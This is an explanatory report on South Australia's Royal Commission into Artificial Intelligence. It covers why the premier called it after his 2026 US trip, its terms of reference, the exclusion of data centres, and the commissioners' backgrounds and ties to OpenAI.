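# South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence

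## What is the royal commission, and why was it called?

South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence (the Commission) is a public inquiry into what the state should do about AI. It is Australia's first royal commission on AI. Premier Peter Malinauskas announced it on 10 August 2026. It began work on 1 October and must give the state government its final report by 1 July 2027. It has three commissioners. The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, the technology industry's national body, and Christopher Manning is a professor of machine learning at Stanford University.

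The government expects the inquiry to cost up to A$3 million, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026). In August, Information Age's *South Australia announces AI royal commission* reported the premier's estimate as "upwards of" $3 million, while InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) put the figure at about $3 million, the same as the state spent on its previous royal commission. State Liberal leader Ashton Hurn, who heads the opposition, objected to the expense. Premier Malinauskas called it "chicken feed" compared with the cost to society of not thinking the questions through.

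### One state in a federation

Australia is a federation. It was formed in 1901 when six self-governing colonies joined to become the states of one country, each wanting to keep control over certain things, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Australian levels of government*. The federal government in Canberra handles defence, foreign affairs, trade and money. The states keep broad powers to legislate and govern, though these are subject to any valid federal law on the same matter, according to a policy brief from the Parliament of Australia. Each state has its own parliament and a government led by a premier, whose role is roughly that of a prime minister for the state. Malinauskas has been South Australia's premier since his Labor party won the state election of March 2022.

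On ABC radio the morning after the announcement, Malinauskas explained why a state should hold an inquiry into a technology that mostly comes from companies in California. He said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that states are responsible for "a whole range of areas of service delivery" separate from the federal government's concerns. Schools and public health services are clear examples. Whatever the federal government decides about AI companies, the state government still has to decide how AI is used in South Australian classrooms.

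The state also had some standing in AI already. In its August announcement, *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*, the South Australian Government said it was the first in the country to have a cabinet minister for AI and had set up an Office for Artificial Intelligence. Adelaide is home to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, a research institute whose chief scientist, Anton van den Hengel, told SBS News that the state had backed AI since 2018, though he has an interest in saying so. *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (Syron, 2026) also quotes him as saying that distance from the rest of the world used to hold Australian industry back, but no longer does with AI.

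### What a royal commission is

A royal commission is a formal public inquiry into a matter of public importance. A government decides to hold one, but the inquiry then runs independently of the government. It formally starts when the Governor, the King's representative in the state, issues letters patent, according to the Law Handbook's *What is a royal commission?*. This document appoints the commissioners and sets out their terms of reference, the written list of matters they are to examine. The commissioners cannot go beyond that list. The inquiry is called "royal" because setting up such inquiries was once a power of the Crown.

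A royal commission has more legal power and prestige than an ordinary government review. Under the state's Royal Commissions Act 1917, commissioners can compel people to appear and to produce documents, and can fine or imprison those who refuse. The Law Handbook ranks royal commissions as the highest form of inquiry in Australia, and governments do not call them often, so calling one marks a subject as serious. The press follows the inquiry, the final report is almost always public, and people expect the government to respond to it.

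Commissioners cannot make law or issue binding orders. They write recommendations, the government decides which to adopt, and the commission then usually ceases to exist. A premier could get recommendations more cheaply from a taskforce or his own department, but a royal commission also provides independence and publicity. Malinauskas, who says he wants his state to lead on AI policy, clearly had a use for both.

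### Looking ahead rather than back

The Rule of Law Institute of Australia's *Royal Commissions* divides royal commissions into investigative ones, meant to discover the truth about something that has happened, and advisory ones, meant to help a government work out a policy. A well-known investigative example is the federal inquiry into the financial sector that Kenneth Hayne led in 2018. He reported in February 2019, and sweeping reforms and new laws for the sector followed. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *What is a royal commission* gives an advisory example, the Royal Commission on Television of 1953–54, held before Australia had television.

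The Commission is advisory. In August the government wrote that the inquiry was meant to develop policy, not to re-examine past events as a court would. It named two of the state's recent royal commissions as models, one on early childhood education and care, the other the Royal Commission into Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence. Under its terms of reference, the second, for example, considered how South Australia could ensure best-practice responses to violence, support recovery and improve coordination between agencies. To answer these questions, it examined existing policies, legislation and funding.

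That was a statement of intent, made seven weeks before the terms of reference existed, and the terms are consistent with it. They ask the commissioners to recommend "policy, legislative or structural reforms" and to consider practical action in the short to medium term, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). No one is on trial. A South Australian who believes that an AI system has wronged her may well have something useful to tell the Commission, but she should not expect it to rule on her case.

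But the television precedent fits only loosely, because in 1953 the government could settle its policy before anyone in the state was watching television. In 2026 the premier was already publicly worried about ChatGPT's effect on schoolchildren. The Commission is advising on a technology that people in the state use every day and that will keep changing while the commissioners write their report.

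### The trip to the United States

The idea seems to have come to Malinauskas quickly, while he was abroad. On Wednesday 29 July he left for a nine-day trade and investment mission to the United States. The programme focused mainly on AI and AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before he left, his stated aim on AI was to make sure that "investment in artificial intelligence is done on our terms", as quoted in InDaily's *LIV Golf on itinerary plus political foes meet face-to-face* (2026).

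That wording responded to local events. In May the AI infrastructure company Firmus Technologies had bought land at Tailem Bend and Port Augusta, two South Australian towns, to build computing facilities worth many billions of dollars. By June people were petitioning to keep data centres (the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on) out of the state, and people in Tailem Bend complained that nobody had consulted them.

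On the East Coast, the premier's AI programme was largely about data centres. He travelled through the district of Virginia known as "Data Centre Alley", visited the developer STACK Infrastructure and held a roundtable with data centre executives in Washington. He also discussed AI with two members of Congress from Virginia. In New York he met Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* helped inspire the state's social media ban for children.

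In California, Malinauskas focused on the technology itself. He met Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on AI skills, research and investment. Godde's *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip* describes it as apparently the first between an Australian state and a major AI company. He also met Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At Apple, he discussed the social media age limit and AI's possible effects on the economy with the outgoing chief executive, Tim Cook. iTnews' *SA gov to hold royal commission into AI* adds Stanford to the list. Malinauskas also, in his words, "fiddled around with" Claude and ChatGPT, and came away impressed.

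After returning home, he said that 70 per cent of his American meetings had concerned AI and its infrastructure. That figure includes meetings with data centre developers as well as with the companies that build the models.

He told the ABC that "within 72 hours of being on the ground" he was "absolutely convinced" that the state should hold an inquiry, and he credited conversations with people who were developing and using the technology. He was in New York on Sunday 2 August and appears to have visited San Francisco at the end of the trip, so if the 72 hours is roughly accurate, he had made up his mind before he visited OpenAI's headquarters there. That would fit with his disclosure on 10 August that he had discussed the plan with major technology companies while he was in America, though he had not told the prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

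This is a bit thin as a basis for a public inquiry. A premier is right to listen to people who build AI systems, because they know more than most about what the next ones will do, but they also gain when a government believes their product will transform everything. Malinauskas did not say that any South Australian study of jobs or schools had persuaded him. But the lack of such evidence is a decent argument for an inquiry, provided the inquiry collects some.

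### The premier's reasons

Making his case at the press conference on 10 August, Malinauskas called AI "an exciting opportunity to advance the cause of humanity" but said that, left unchecked, it was also a "material risk" to society and to work. James reported in *South Australia unveils landmark AI royal commission* that he spoke of a "fork in the road", where the country could either let the industry arrive and develop without rules or set guardrails that put people first. He believed only governments had the tools to set those guardrails.

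Work came up more than any other issue. The premier warned that demand for some jobs could fall rapidly. When he introduced the commissioners in October, he called Ross's expertise "critical" because the future of work was one of the inquiry's key concerns. Unions had been asking for a similar inquiry for years. SA Unions, the state's union body, welcomed the announcement and cited an Ipsos poll in which 53 per cent of workers expected AI to make the job market worse within three to five years, though the poll cannot show whether they are right. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told SBS that AI might eventually create more jobs than it destroyed. But he was struck by the speed of the change, saying that workers had decades to adapt to earlier industrial revolutions, while this one was happening "almost overnight".

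The premier also said he hated the idea of AI taking over the creative industries, and of children leaving school able to use ChatGPT but unable to read, write or do arithmetic.

Malinauskas's reasons rested on his view that AI would match human intelligence and soon exceed it. He said people had "never before in human history" worked with something "smarter than us", and that its intelligence would grow "at warp speed" over the next two years. Information Age took this as a reference to artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people in all areas, which several companies are trying to build. It is unusual for a state premier to talk this way. His view explains his third reason, that policy was lagging, and he wrote on X that public policy around the world was too small a response to the changes on the way.

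In July Albanese had announced plans for federal AI legislation in 2027, but these largely concerned data centres and copyright. Malinauskas called data centres "simply an infrastructure play" and said "the main game" was how people would use the technology. Walsh suggested that the state's move might reflect frustration with the pace in Canberra. Malinauskas was less blunt, but he did suggest that federal as well as state authorities could adopt the Commission's recommendations.

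The experience of social media was another reason for the inquiry. South Australia had started the push that led to a national social media ban for under-16s, and Malinauskas thought that AI "gone bad" would be far worse, making social media seem "a walk in the park". He didn't say how to measure this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The stronger part of the argument is about timing, and it holds even if AI turns out to do less harm than social media did. Governments dealt with social media only after a generation of children had grown up on it. Walsh, who is not an advocate for the industry, also concluded that with AI there was perhaps a chance to do a bit more in advance.

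### The objection about speed

A nine-month inquiry seems too slow to keep up with AI if the technology is moving as fast as the premier believes. Kate Chaney, an independent federal MP, made this criticism the day after the announcement. She credited Malinauskas with recognising the urgency, but said a royal commission was "very slow, and takes too long". She preferred a standing committee of the federal parliament.

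Malinauskas replied that the state would not hold back new AI rules or policies until the report arrived, and the government was still giving that assurance in October. The promise is harder to keep than to make, because a minister who has just asked three experts what to do can easily justify waiting for their answer. He also conceded that the Commission "won't necessarily give all the specific policy prescriptions" for individual AI models, but said it could "put in place the architecture" of a society in which AI works for people. On that view, the useful recommendations will be the ones that do not depend on which model is newest in July 2027, such as who in government is responsible for what, or how a school or hospital decides whether to adopt a system. That is a sensible aim, but it means the report will probably not contain detailed rules on particular products.

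### Timeline

On 10 August, Premier Malinauskas promised the full terms of reference and the names of three commissioners within six weeks, according to Xinhua's *South Australia announces major inquiry into AI* (2026). Both came ten days late, on 1 October, when Malinauskas introduced the panel to reporters. The commission was due to start work that day.

The Department of the Premier and Cabinet (2026) promised public submissions, community forums, surveys, industry roundtables and targeted consultations when it announced the appointments, but gave no dates for them.

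| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2026 | Malinauskas leaves for the United States |
| 9 August 2026 | He issues a statement on the memorandum of understanding with OpenAI |
| 10 August 2026 | He announces the Commission in Adelaide |
| 1 October 2026 | Ross, Pounder and Manning take up their appointments; the government releases the terms of reference; work begins |
| 1 July 2027 | Last day for the final report |

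## What has it been asked to examine?

Under its terms of reference, the Commission is to examine what AI means for South Australia's economy and society, and how the state can use it safely and for public benefit. The Department of the Premier and Cabinet says the government published the terms on the Commission's website when it named the commissioners. The Queenslander and Information Age report that they cover seven subjects: economic growth, social benefits and harms, law, work, education, the simplification of state regulation, and the public service. The government included data centres in its list of subjects in August, but they are outside the final scope.

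### The seven subjects

On the economy, the commissioners are to examine the opportunities, barriers and policy settings for AI to improve productivity, innovation and growth, and how it could help local industry compete nationally and abroad. In practice they need to find out why, say, a winery or a machine shop isn't using AI already, and whether the state government can do anything about the reason. (It may not be able to. If the tools simply don't pay for themselves in a small business, there is little for a minister to fix.)

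The social item is the least specific. It covers how the state can gain the social benefits of AI while protecting people from its risks. These could range from captions for a deaf student to a scam that uses a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings. The commissioners will have to identify the benefits and harms that a state can affect.

The commissioners are to identify policy, legislative and regulatory frameworks for AI in industry, government, research and the community. That means reviewing existing law, finding the uses of AI it doesn't cover and proposing who should fill the gaps. The Queenslander writes that the frameworks should "encourage" safe and responsible development and use, which seems to assume that more AI would be good if people use it well. The commissioners could presumably still recommend banning a particular use.

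The item on work covers the labour market and workplace practices, including ways to soften AI's effects on employment. The commissioners have to judge which jobs in the state are most exposed and what retraining or other help would be worth paying for. "Workplace practices" should also cover algorithmic management, the use of software to roster, pace, monitor, assess or select workers, which can change a job considerably without abolishing it.

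The Queenslander says the commission will examine how the education system uses AI, while Information Age says it will examine how the system should adapt to AI. The second description is broader, because a school that bans chatbots in class still has to decide what to do about essays students may write with them at home. Either way, the commissioners will need to advise on what students should learn, how teachers should assess it, and which AI tools belong in a classroom.

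The commissioners are also to examine how AI could streamline and simplify the state's regulatory environment. AI could help with rules of any kind, for example by finding duplicated requirements in old regulations or helping a café owner with her licence applications. Finally, they are to examine the opportunities and risks of AI across the public service, so they will need to say which tasks agencies can hand over to AI and who is accountable to the citizen when a system makes a mistake.

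### What the commissioners must weigh

The commissioners must consider the need for practical action in the short to medium term when making recommendations. The Queenslander does not specify how many years that covers. The requirement will probably favour measures a minister could start within a year or two, such as a purchasing rule for school software, over plans for the 2040s.

They must also consider the importance of innovation remaining "human-centric". The term has no settled meaning, though it resembles the premier's talk of using AI in a way that puts people first. It could mean that a person always makes the final decision or that the technology leaves people better off, and these goals can conflict. If a hospital's software read scans more accurately on its own than with a doctor free to overrule it, patients would be better off without that veto, and it isn't obvious which arrangement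 would be human-centric.

The commission has also been asked to consider AI's current and future effect on "systemic trust, civics and the democratic process". Systemic trust is presumably people's confidence in institutions such as courts and governments. AI could damage that confidence if someone used it to fake a recording of a candidate, but it might help by clearly explaining a bill before parliament. Because this is a consideration rather than a main subject, the final report could cover it in a few paragraphs.

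### How the list changed after August

On 10 August the South Australian Government listed five areas that the terms would focus on. Four of them survived in some form.

| Subject | August list | October terms, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | No separate item | Productivity, innovation, growth and competitiveness |
| Social effects | No separate item | Social benefits, and safeguards against risks |
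| Regulation | Settings for the state, and settings that need national management | Frameworks for safe and responsible AI; use of AI to simplify state regulation |
| Work | Skills and workforce | Labour market and workplace practices |
| Education | Schools, higher education and vocational training | How the system should use and adapt to AI |
| Public services | State services, including health | Opportunities and risks across the public service |
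| Infrastructure | AI infrastructure, energy, water and the electricity grid | Outside the scope |
| Trust and democracy | Not listed | A matter for the commissioners to consider |

The additions are smaller than they look in the table, because the August announcement had already promised a general inquiry into economic and social opportunities and challenges. The October accounts no longer mention health by name, but an inquiry into AI in public services would almost certainly cover public hospitals. The government removed only infrastructure, the subject South Australians were already arguing about.

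### The fight over data centres

Firmus Technologies wants to build data centres on the land it bought in May at Tailem Bend and at Stirling North, near Port Augusta. If both sites win planning approval and reach full size, they could together draw up to about twice as much electricity as South Australia now uses on average. Firmus' web page *South Australia Community Hub* lists planned power connections of about 1.2 gigawatts at Tailem Bend and 1.5 gigawatts at Stirling North. The state uses 1.3 gigawatts on average and 3.3 at its peak, according to the South Australian Government's *Data Centre Strategy*. In June Firmus signed a 12-year supply agreement for its first 600 megawatts, nearly half the state's average demand.

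InDaily's *‘Fear developing in a vacuum’* (2026) reported that Jonathan Pietzsch, acting mayor of Coorong District Council, which covers Tailem Bend, learned of the proposal there when the media contacted him. In September 2025, the state had changed its planning law so that data centres could get approval as essential infrastructure, a route that bypasses local councils. Pietzsch said his council had "no control and zero say". Developers who take this route still need advice from SA Water, the state's water utility, that there is enough water, and a certificate from the state's Technical Regulator that the project meets the power system's requirements.

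Residents worried about water, power and noise. Water was central to the online petition *No room for AI data centers in South Australia*, which predicted that farmers and families would go without. It gathered 4,388 signatures in less than two weeks. The petition probably overstates the danger, at least for the designs Firmus describes. The company plans closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates around the building instead of evaporating. Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the industry group Data Centres Australia, said the more powerful chips used for AI had moved the industry towards this kind of cooling. But in June Firmus was still modelling conditions at the South Australian sites and had no water forecast to publish, so residents had to rely on the company's assurances.

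Electricity looks like the harder problem. Pietzsch said Tailem Bend already had frequent outages, and Tom Venning, a federal MP from the state, doubted that South Australia had the reliable power that data centres need. Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who had welcomed the inquiry, told Syron that Australia was building data centres faster than renewables, and that one proposed centre in New South Wales could use about five per cent of the electricity the country generates. The state government's answer is more wind and solar. Its strategy lists 25 gigawatts of renewable projects under development, but only 4.2 gigawatts in operation and 1.8 under construction. Wind and solar farms also produce well below their full capacity much of the time.

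The job figures also differ. Firmus expects at least 400 direct full-time roles at each site. The government estimates that a one-gigawatt centre, about the size of the Tailem Bend project, would create 200 to 300 ongoing jobs, plus 500 to 1,000 construction jobs over six or seven years. Firmus may be including some construction work in its figure.

Malinauskas released the strategy on 23 June, while the petition was still circulating. In InDaily's *‘We need data centres’* (2026), he compared the worries to early complaints about wind farm noise, which he said "shouldn't be dismissed lightly". He promised "very substantial" consultation with regional communities, but called some of the commentary on water outdated and exaggerated. The strategy promises a Data Centre and AI Infrastructure Act to speed up development and require developers to match new demand with new energy supply and use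 water sustainably. It also allows an official, the Coordinator General, to take over decisions on a data centre from other bodies, acquire land for it and modify or exclude regulations.

Capital Brief reported that Dennett's group welcomed the certainty this would give investors. Robert Simms, the state Greens leader, said the government should be "slamming on the brakes". Venning wanted Australia to be at the forefront of the technology, but objected that large AI companies might pay no council rates in districts short of money.

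Murray Bridge News' *Virgo wants answers over proposed AI data factory near Tailem Bend* reported that an information session Firmus held in July made many people in the region more anxious, and that the local state MP, Jason Virgo, was asking for more transparency and consultation. On 13 August, three days after the premier announced the Commission, the government went ahead with new rules that removed some preparatory works for data centres from the legal definition of development, according to the law firm Norman Waterhouse's *Planning, Development and Infrastructure (General) (Data Centres) Amendment Regulations 2026*.

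### Why data centres are outside the scope

The written list of 10 August would have put much of this dispute before the Commission. But according to *South Australia announces royal commission into AI* (Maguire, 2026), Malinauskas was already saying that the inquiry would focus on how people use AI rather than on data centres or infrastructure. The only reason he seems to have given in public is that data centres are "simply an infrastructure play".

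A better reason came two weeks later, on 26 August, when National Cabinet (the prime minister and the state and territory leaders) agreed to develop mandatory national standards for large data centres. The standards will cover energy, water, land use, skills and training, and the federal government intends to legislate them in early 2027, according to W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026). *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as turning a federal policy into a commitment shared by nine governments.

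The leaders didn't settle everything. Queensland and the Northern Territory rejected a rule requiring new data centres to run on renewable energy, and Albanese moved to a more "flexible" position, as Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) reported. Still, with federal standards due in early 2027 and a state Act in preparation, advice from the Commission in July 2027 could easily have come too late to matter. Inquiries in the federal Senate and the New South Wales parliament were also examining the subject, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*.

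But the exclusion denies people in Tailem Bend a good opportunity to test the government's figures on power and jobs at an independent inquiry. That matters because the government wants the data centres and is also writing the law on them. AI's use and its infrastructure are also harder to separate than the premier suggested. Under his own strategy, the government expects developers to invest in local AI companies and to give South Australians access to computing power on favourable terms, which bears directly on the Commission's work on growth. The petition includes complaints about both water and students who let AI do their writing.

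Nobody appears to have objected publicly to the exclusion itself. The Greens, Venning and the petitioners were arguing about the data centres months before the final terms came out. People will very likely raise data centres at the community forums, and the Department of the Premier and Cabinet lists "infrastructure experts" among those the Commission will hear. But the commissioners have to stay within their terms, so residents won't get a recommendation on the Firmus projects from them.

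### Copyright, creative work and the most advanced models

Creative work also lost its place between August and October, but this drew much less attention. In August, according to Cyber Daily, the premier said AI needed a serious policy response in areas including "arts and culture". The government said it expected the Commission to hear from representatives of the creative industries. Its October statement mentions unions, teachers, students and technology developers, but no one from the arts. The Queenslander and Information Age mention neither copyright nor creative work in their accounts of the terms.

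This makes sense for copyright, which is a matter of federal law that the federal government is already working on. Creative work is different, because an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is a worker, and the item on the labour market is broad enough to include her. Malinauskas had said he hated the idea of AI usurping the creative industries, so it is a little surprising that his government did not name them.

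The two accounts also don't mention severe risks from the most advanced models, such as a system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers cannot control. This is an odd omission, because the premier's case for the inquiry relied on AI becoming smarter than people within a few years. The commissioners could still choose to examine such risks, since the phrase about protecting society from risks is broad enough to cover them. Testing the models is hardly a job for a state, and the federal AI Safety Institute is meant to help identify future risks, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. But a state runs hospitals and a water utility, and it would have to cope if an AI-assisted attack shut one down. Advice on preparing for such an attack seems to fit the terms.

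### Seven subjects in nine months

Before the terms existed, Walsh warned that the breadth of AI would be a challenge for an inquiry on a fairly tight schedule. He told Syron the inquiry would need "some very carefully crafted terms of reference" to report quickly with focused recommendations.

Removing data centres narrowed the Commission's scope, but it is still broad, because the economy, work, education, regulation and public services make up most of what a state government deals with. *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution* (Mitchell, 2026) called it one of the most comprehensive AI inquiries by an Australian state government. That breadth makes the inquiry harder to finish on time. The commissioners have 273 days between 1 October and 1 July. If they split the time evenly, each of the seven subjects would get 39 days, including the time to collect submissions, hold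 forums and write the chapter. They can work on several subjects at once, so this is only a rough guide.

The commissioners can use the preference for practical action in the short to medium term to narrow their task. The terms, as reported, do not rank the subjects, but Malinauskas called the future of work one of the key focuses. If the commissioners follow his lead, their report may be strong on jobs and thin on several other subjects, which would probably be more useful than covering all seven in general terms.

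The wide scope also makes it harder for the government to keep its promise that the inquiry will not delay any state AI rule or policy. The government has not waited to act on data centres, but those are outside the Commission's terms. A better test is the statewide AI strategy the government says it has commissioned. The strategy is meant to guide the use of AI in the community, the economy and the public sector, which is very close to the Commission's own subject. If officials publish it first, the commissioners may spend the last part of their inquiry reviewing a policy that is a few months old. Holding it back to see what the commissioners recommend would break the government's promise.

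## Who are the commissioners, and how independent are they?

In August, Premier Malinauskas promised an international search for commissioners. InDaily reported that he wanted people with "public policy experience thinking through issues of work and labour" and people who knew the technology. The government chose a former judge who has spent much of his career on work and wages, a technology policy specialist who has represented OpenAI, and a Stanford professor of machine learning.

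### Iain Ross

Ross, the chair, was once assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation, where he helped negotiate universal superannuation (compulsory retirement savings that employers pay into) and enterprise bargaining (pay deals that cover one employer rather than a whole industry). He was later a judge of the Victorian Supreme Court and the Federal Court, according to the Department of the Premier and Cabinet. For more than a decade until late 2022, he led the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that sets minimum wages and settles workplace disputes.

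Ross now sits on the Reserve Bank's Monetary Policy Board, which sets interest rates, and chairs the Net Zero Economy Authority, a federal body that helps workers and regions through the move away from fossil fuels. His work at the authority may be the more useful preparation. If AI eliminates some occupations in South Australia, the state will face much the same problem as a town whose coal-fired power station is closing, and Ross already works on how governments can respond.

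Malinauskas wanted a labour specialist as chair because he was concerned about the future of work. According to Information Age, he told reporters that AI was changing, "most critically", the way people work, and that Ross had a "full appreciation" of how government policy could affect it. An employer might be uneasy about a former union official writing recommendations on algorithmic management, but Ross left that role long ago and then spent ten years at a tribunal whose decisions bind both employers and unions.

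The government's biography of him lists no work on AI, so he will presumably rely on his two colleagues to explain what the systems can do.

### Kate Pounder

Pounder grew up in South Australia and graduated from the University of Adelaide, but now lives in Canberra. She is the only commissioner whose government biography includes a local background. Earlier in her career she spent 15 years in technology and communications policy, working for the federal government, the television broadcaster Network Ten and the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. These details come from a biography in papers that the federal industry department released under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026). She was also a consultant at McKinsey, according to Essential Energy (2025), an electricity distributor in New South Wales. She joined its board in June 2025 for a three-year term.

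She and Andrew Charlton built AlphaBeta, an economics advisory firm that they sold to the consultancy Accenture. Charlton is now the federal assistant minister for the digital economy. The connection could be useful to the inquiry, whose recommendations may need help from the federal government.

Pounder ran the Tech Council of Australia, which lobbies for the technology industry, from mid-2021 until early 2024. (Information Age says she left in early 2025, but DISR's papers give February 2024, which fits the two and a half years that Information Age gives for her tenure.) The council's founding members included the Australian arms of Google and Microsoft, according to *Technology Council of Australia names Kate Pounder as inaugural CEO*. Under Pounder, the council set a goal of 1.2 million technology jobs in Australia by 2030.

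She has since led a review of New South Wales's innovation system, a similar job for another state. She also chairs RNA Australia and sits on the boards of the Tech Policy Design Institute and Sydney's Powerhouse Museum.

### Christopher Manning

Manning, a linguist and computer scientist originally from Queensland, is one of the world's most cited researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how to get computers to handle human language and that led to chatbots such as ChatGPT. He directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 2018 to 2025 and co-founded the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The government's description of him as "the lead AI researcher at Stanford University" is loose, because he no longer runs the laboratory and Stanford has many AI researchers.

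When a company tells the commissioners that its software can mark essays or triage patients, Manning can ask how it was tested and recognise a poor answer. He can also advise on which limits of current systems are likely to be gone by the time the commission's report comes out.

None of the three commissioners' biographies includes work in a school or a hospital, although the terms of reference cover both education and public services. Nobody seems to have complained about this. The Commission plans to hear from teachers and students, and nine months of submissions should fill some of the gap, but the commissioners will write the recommendations.

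### What Pounder did for OpenAI

When the government announced the panel, it disclosed that Pounder "has worked with OpenAI", but gave no dates and did not describe the work. The public record contains more detail than the government disclosed.

OpenAI hired Pounder as its Australian policy liaison in mid-2025, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI becomes Tech Council member as it expands in Australia*. OpenAI joined the Tech Council after she had left it. She explained her decision in Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire*, saying that it was a "momentous time for Australia" and that it was important for a company like OpenAI to contribute to policy reviews and for Australian decision makers to "get to question them directly". Her email address had a different domain from those of OpenAI's regular staff, so she may have been a contractor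 rather than an employee.

The papers from DISR show her dealing with the federal government for the company over about five months:

| Date | What the papers record |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | OpenAI's list of attendees for a meeting with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, includes her as "Policy at OpenAI" |
| 22 August 2025 | She gives confidential notice that OpenAI will open an Australian office, and invites a comment from Ayres |
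| 23 October 2025 | She sends a briefing on ChatGPT's protections for users under 18, including parental controls |
| 12–13 November 2025 | She arranges a meeting with Charlton's chief of staff |
| 1 December 2025 | An adviser to Ayres sends her the federal government's National AI Plan the evening before its release |
| 3–4 December 2025 | She sends ministers' staff the schedule and draft announcements for the launch of OpenAI for Australia |

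OpenAI described the last item as a programme covering AI infrastructure, workforce skills and the local AI industry. It included training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Australia's ambassador in Washington that Pounder was one of four people "driving much of the Australia portfolio".

This was ordinary lobbying, and nothing in the papers suggests that she did anything improper. The papers matter because the Commission will advise on most of the subjects in OpenAI's economic blueprint for Australia. Federal officials expected the company to raise the blueprint at the June meeting, the day before its launch. The blueprint called for national AI training for workers, AI literacy in schools and universities, more AI in government services, and purchasing rules that make it easier to pilot new products. It also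 criticised Australia's "wait and see" approach to AI and urged the country to act more boldly.

If the commission receives a submission similar to the blueprint, Pounder will be judging an argument that OpenAI, her former client, made to ministers while she was working for it. She probably didn't write the blueprint, since OpenAI had discussed the idea with the department in May, before the first record of her working for the company, and she may not agree with all of it.

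It is unclear when Pounder's work for OpenAI ended. Her last email in the release is dated 4 December 2025, and by February 2026 other OpenAI staff were arranging a meeting with Charlton at a summit in India. Capital Brief's *OpenAI adds former TikTok, Airbnb exec Brent Thomas to Sydney team* reported that the company's new head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand would start on 30 March. If Pounder finished in December, the gap before she became a commissioner was only about ten months, and it may have been shorter.

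### The other interests

Manning's business roles have had less attention. He is a general partner at the venture capital firm AIX Ventures and a distinguished member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI. Information Age reported both positions when the government named the panel, but the government's announcement mentions neither.

General partners in a venture fund normally choose its investments and take a share of the profits, so Manning may gain financially when AI start-ups do well. A state inquiry is unlikely to have much effect on the value of a Californian start-up. But he would have a real conflict of interest if one of the fund's companies, or Moonlake, wanted to sell to South Australian schools or agencies. Neither the government nor Information Age lists the fund's holdings, so an outsider can't tell how likely that is.

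Ross's interests are nearly all public appointments. The Net Zero Economy Authority's *Board Register of Interests* (2026) lists two that the state left out. He is an adjunct professor at the University of Sydney Business School and sits on an expert committee of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. These look more like qualifications than conflicts. His work at the authority and Pounder's seat at Essential Energy would have mattered more if data centres, which use a lot of electricity, had stayed in the terms of reference.

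| Commissioner | Role | In the state government's announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | Reserve Bank's Monetary Policy Board | Yes |
| Ross | Chair, Net Zero Economy Authority | Yes |
| Ross | Former union official | Yes |
| Ross | International Labour Organization committee; University of Sydney | No |
| Pounder | Former head of the Tech Council of Australia | Yes |
| Pounder | Work for OpenAI | Yes, without role or dates |
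| Pounder | Essential Energy and other boards | Yes |
| Manning | Stanford professor | Yes |
| Manning | General partner, AIX Ventures | No |
| Manning | Technical staff, Moonlake AI | No |

It is odd that the government's announcement mentions a museum board but not a venture capital partnership in the industry under review. Whoever wrote it probably wanted to show off the panel's credentials rather than disclose its interests.

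### The state's agreement with OpenAI

The state government also has a tie to OpenAI. During his American trip, Premier Malinauskas signed a memorandum of understanding with Greg Brockman at the company's San Francisco headquarters. He announced the royal commission after he came home, and Lawyerly, a legal news service, noted that the signing had come just days earlier.

Under the agreement, the two sides will "explore opportunities" to develop AI skills, speed up local research and innovation, attract investment and spread the benefits of AI across the state. Godde reported that Malinauskas promised any project would be "human-led" and subject to the usual legal, privacy, security and procurement safeguards. Agreeing to "explore" commits neither side to much, and the news reports mention no payment in either direction, no binding duties and no division of work between the state and the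 company.

The South Australian government does not appear to have published the memorandum, so those terms are hard to check. By contrast, the Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic in April. The UK government's published *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future purchasing decisions open. South Australia's memorandum may well have similar clauses, since they are common in such documents.

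An agreement like this can still involve a lot of money. Singapore's memorandum came with a commitment by OpenAI of more than S$300 million, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Malinauskas has announced no such commitment, but if he hopes for one, he has a reason to want a report that OpenAI finds acceptable.

### Does any of this compromise the inquiry?

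In August the South Australian Government promised a "dedicated, independent" royal commission. The case for doubting its independence rests on how many of the people involved have dealings with OpenAI. The government chose the commissioners, set their terms and will receive their report. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, is one of the reasons Premier Malinauskas gave for worrying about schools. One of the commissioners represented OpenAI to federal ministers less than a year before her appointment.

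If the commissioners recommended, for example, that the state teach every worker to use AI, OpenAI would be an obvious candidate for the work, because it already runs such courses for large Australian employers and has an agreement with the state on AI skills. The recommendation might be very good, but a union or a rival company could fairly ask whether the commissioners had considered cheaper courses, or courses that don't teach people to use one company's product.

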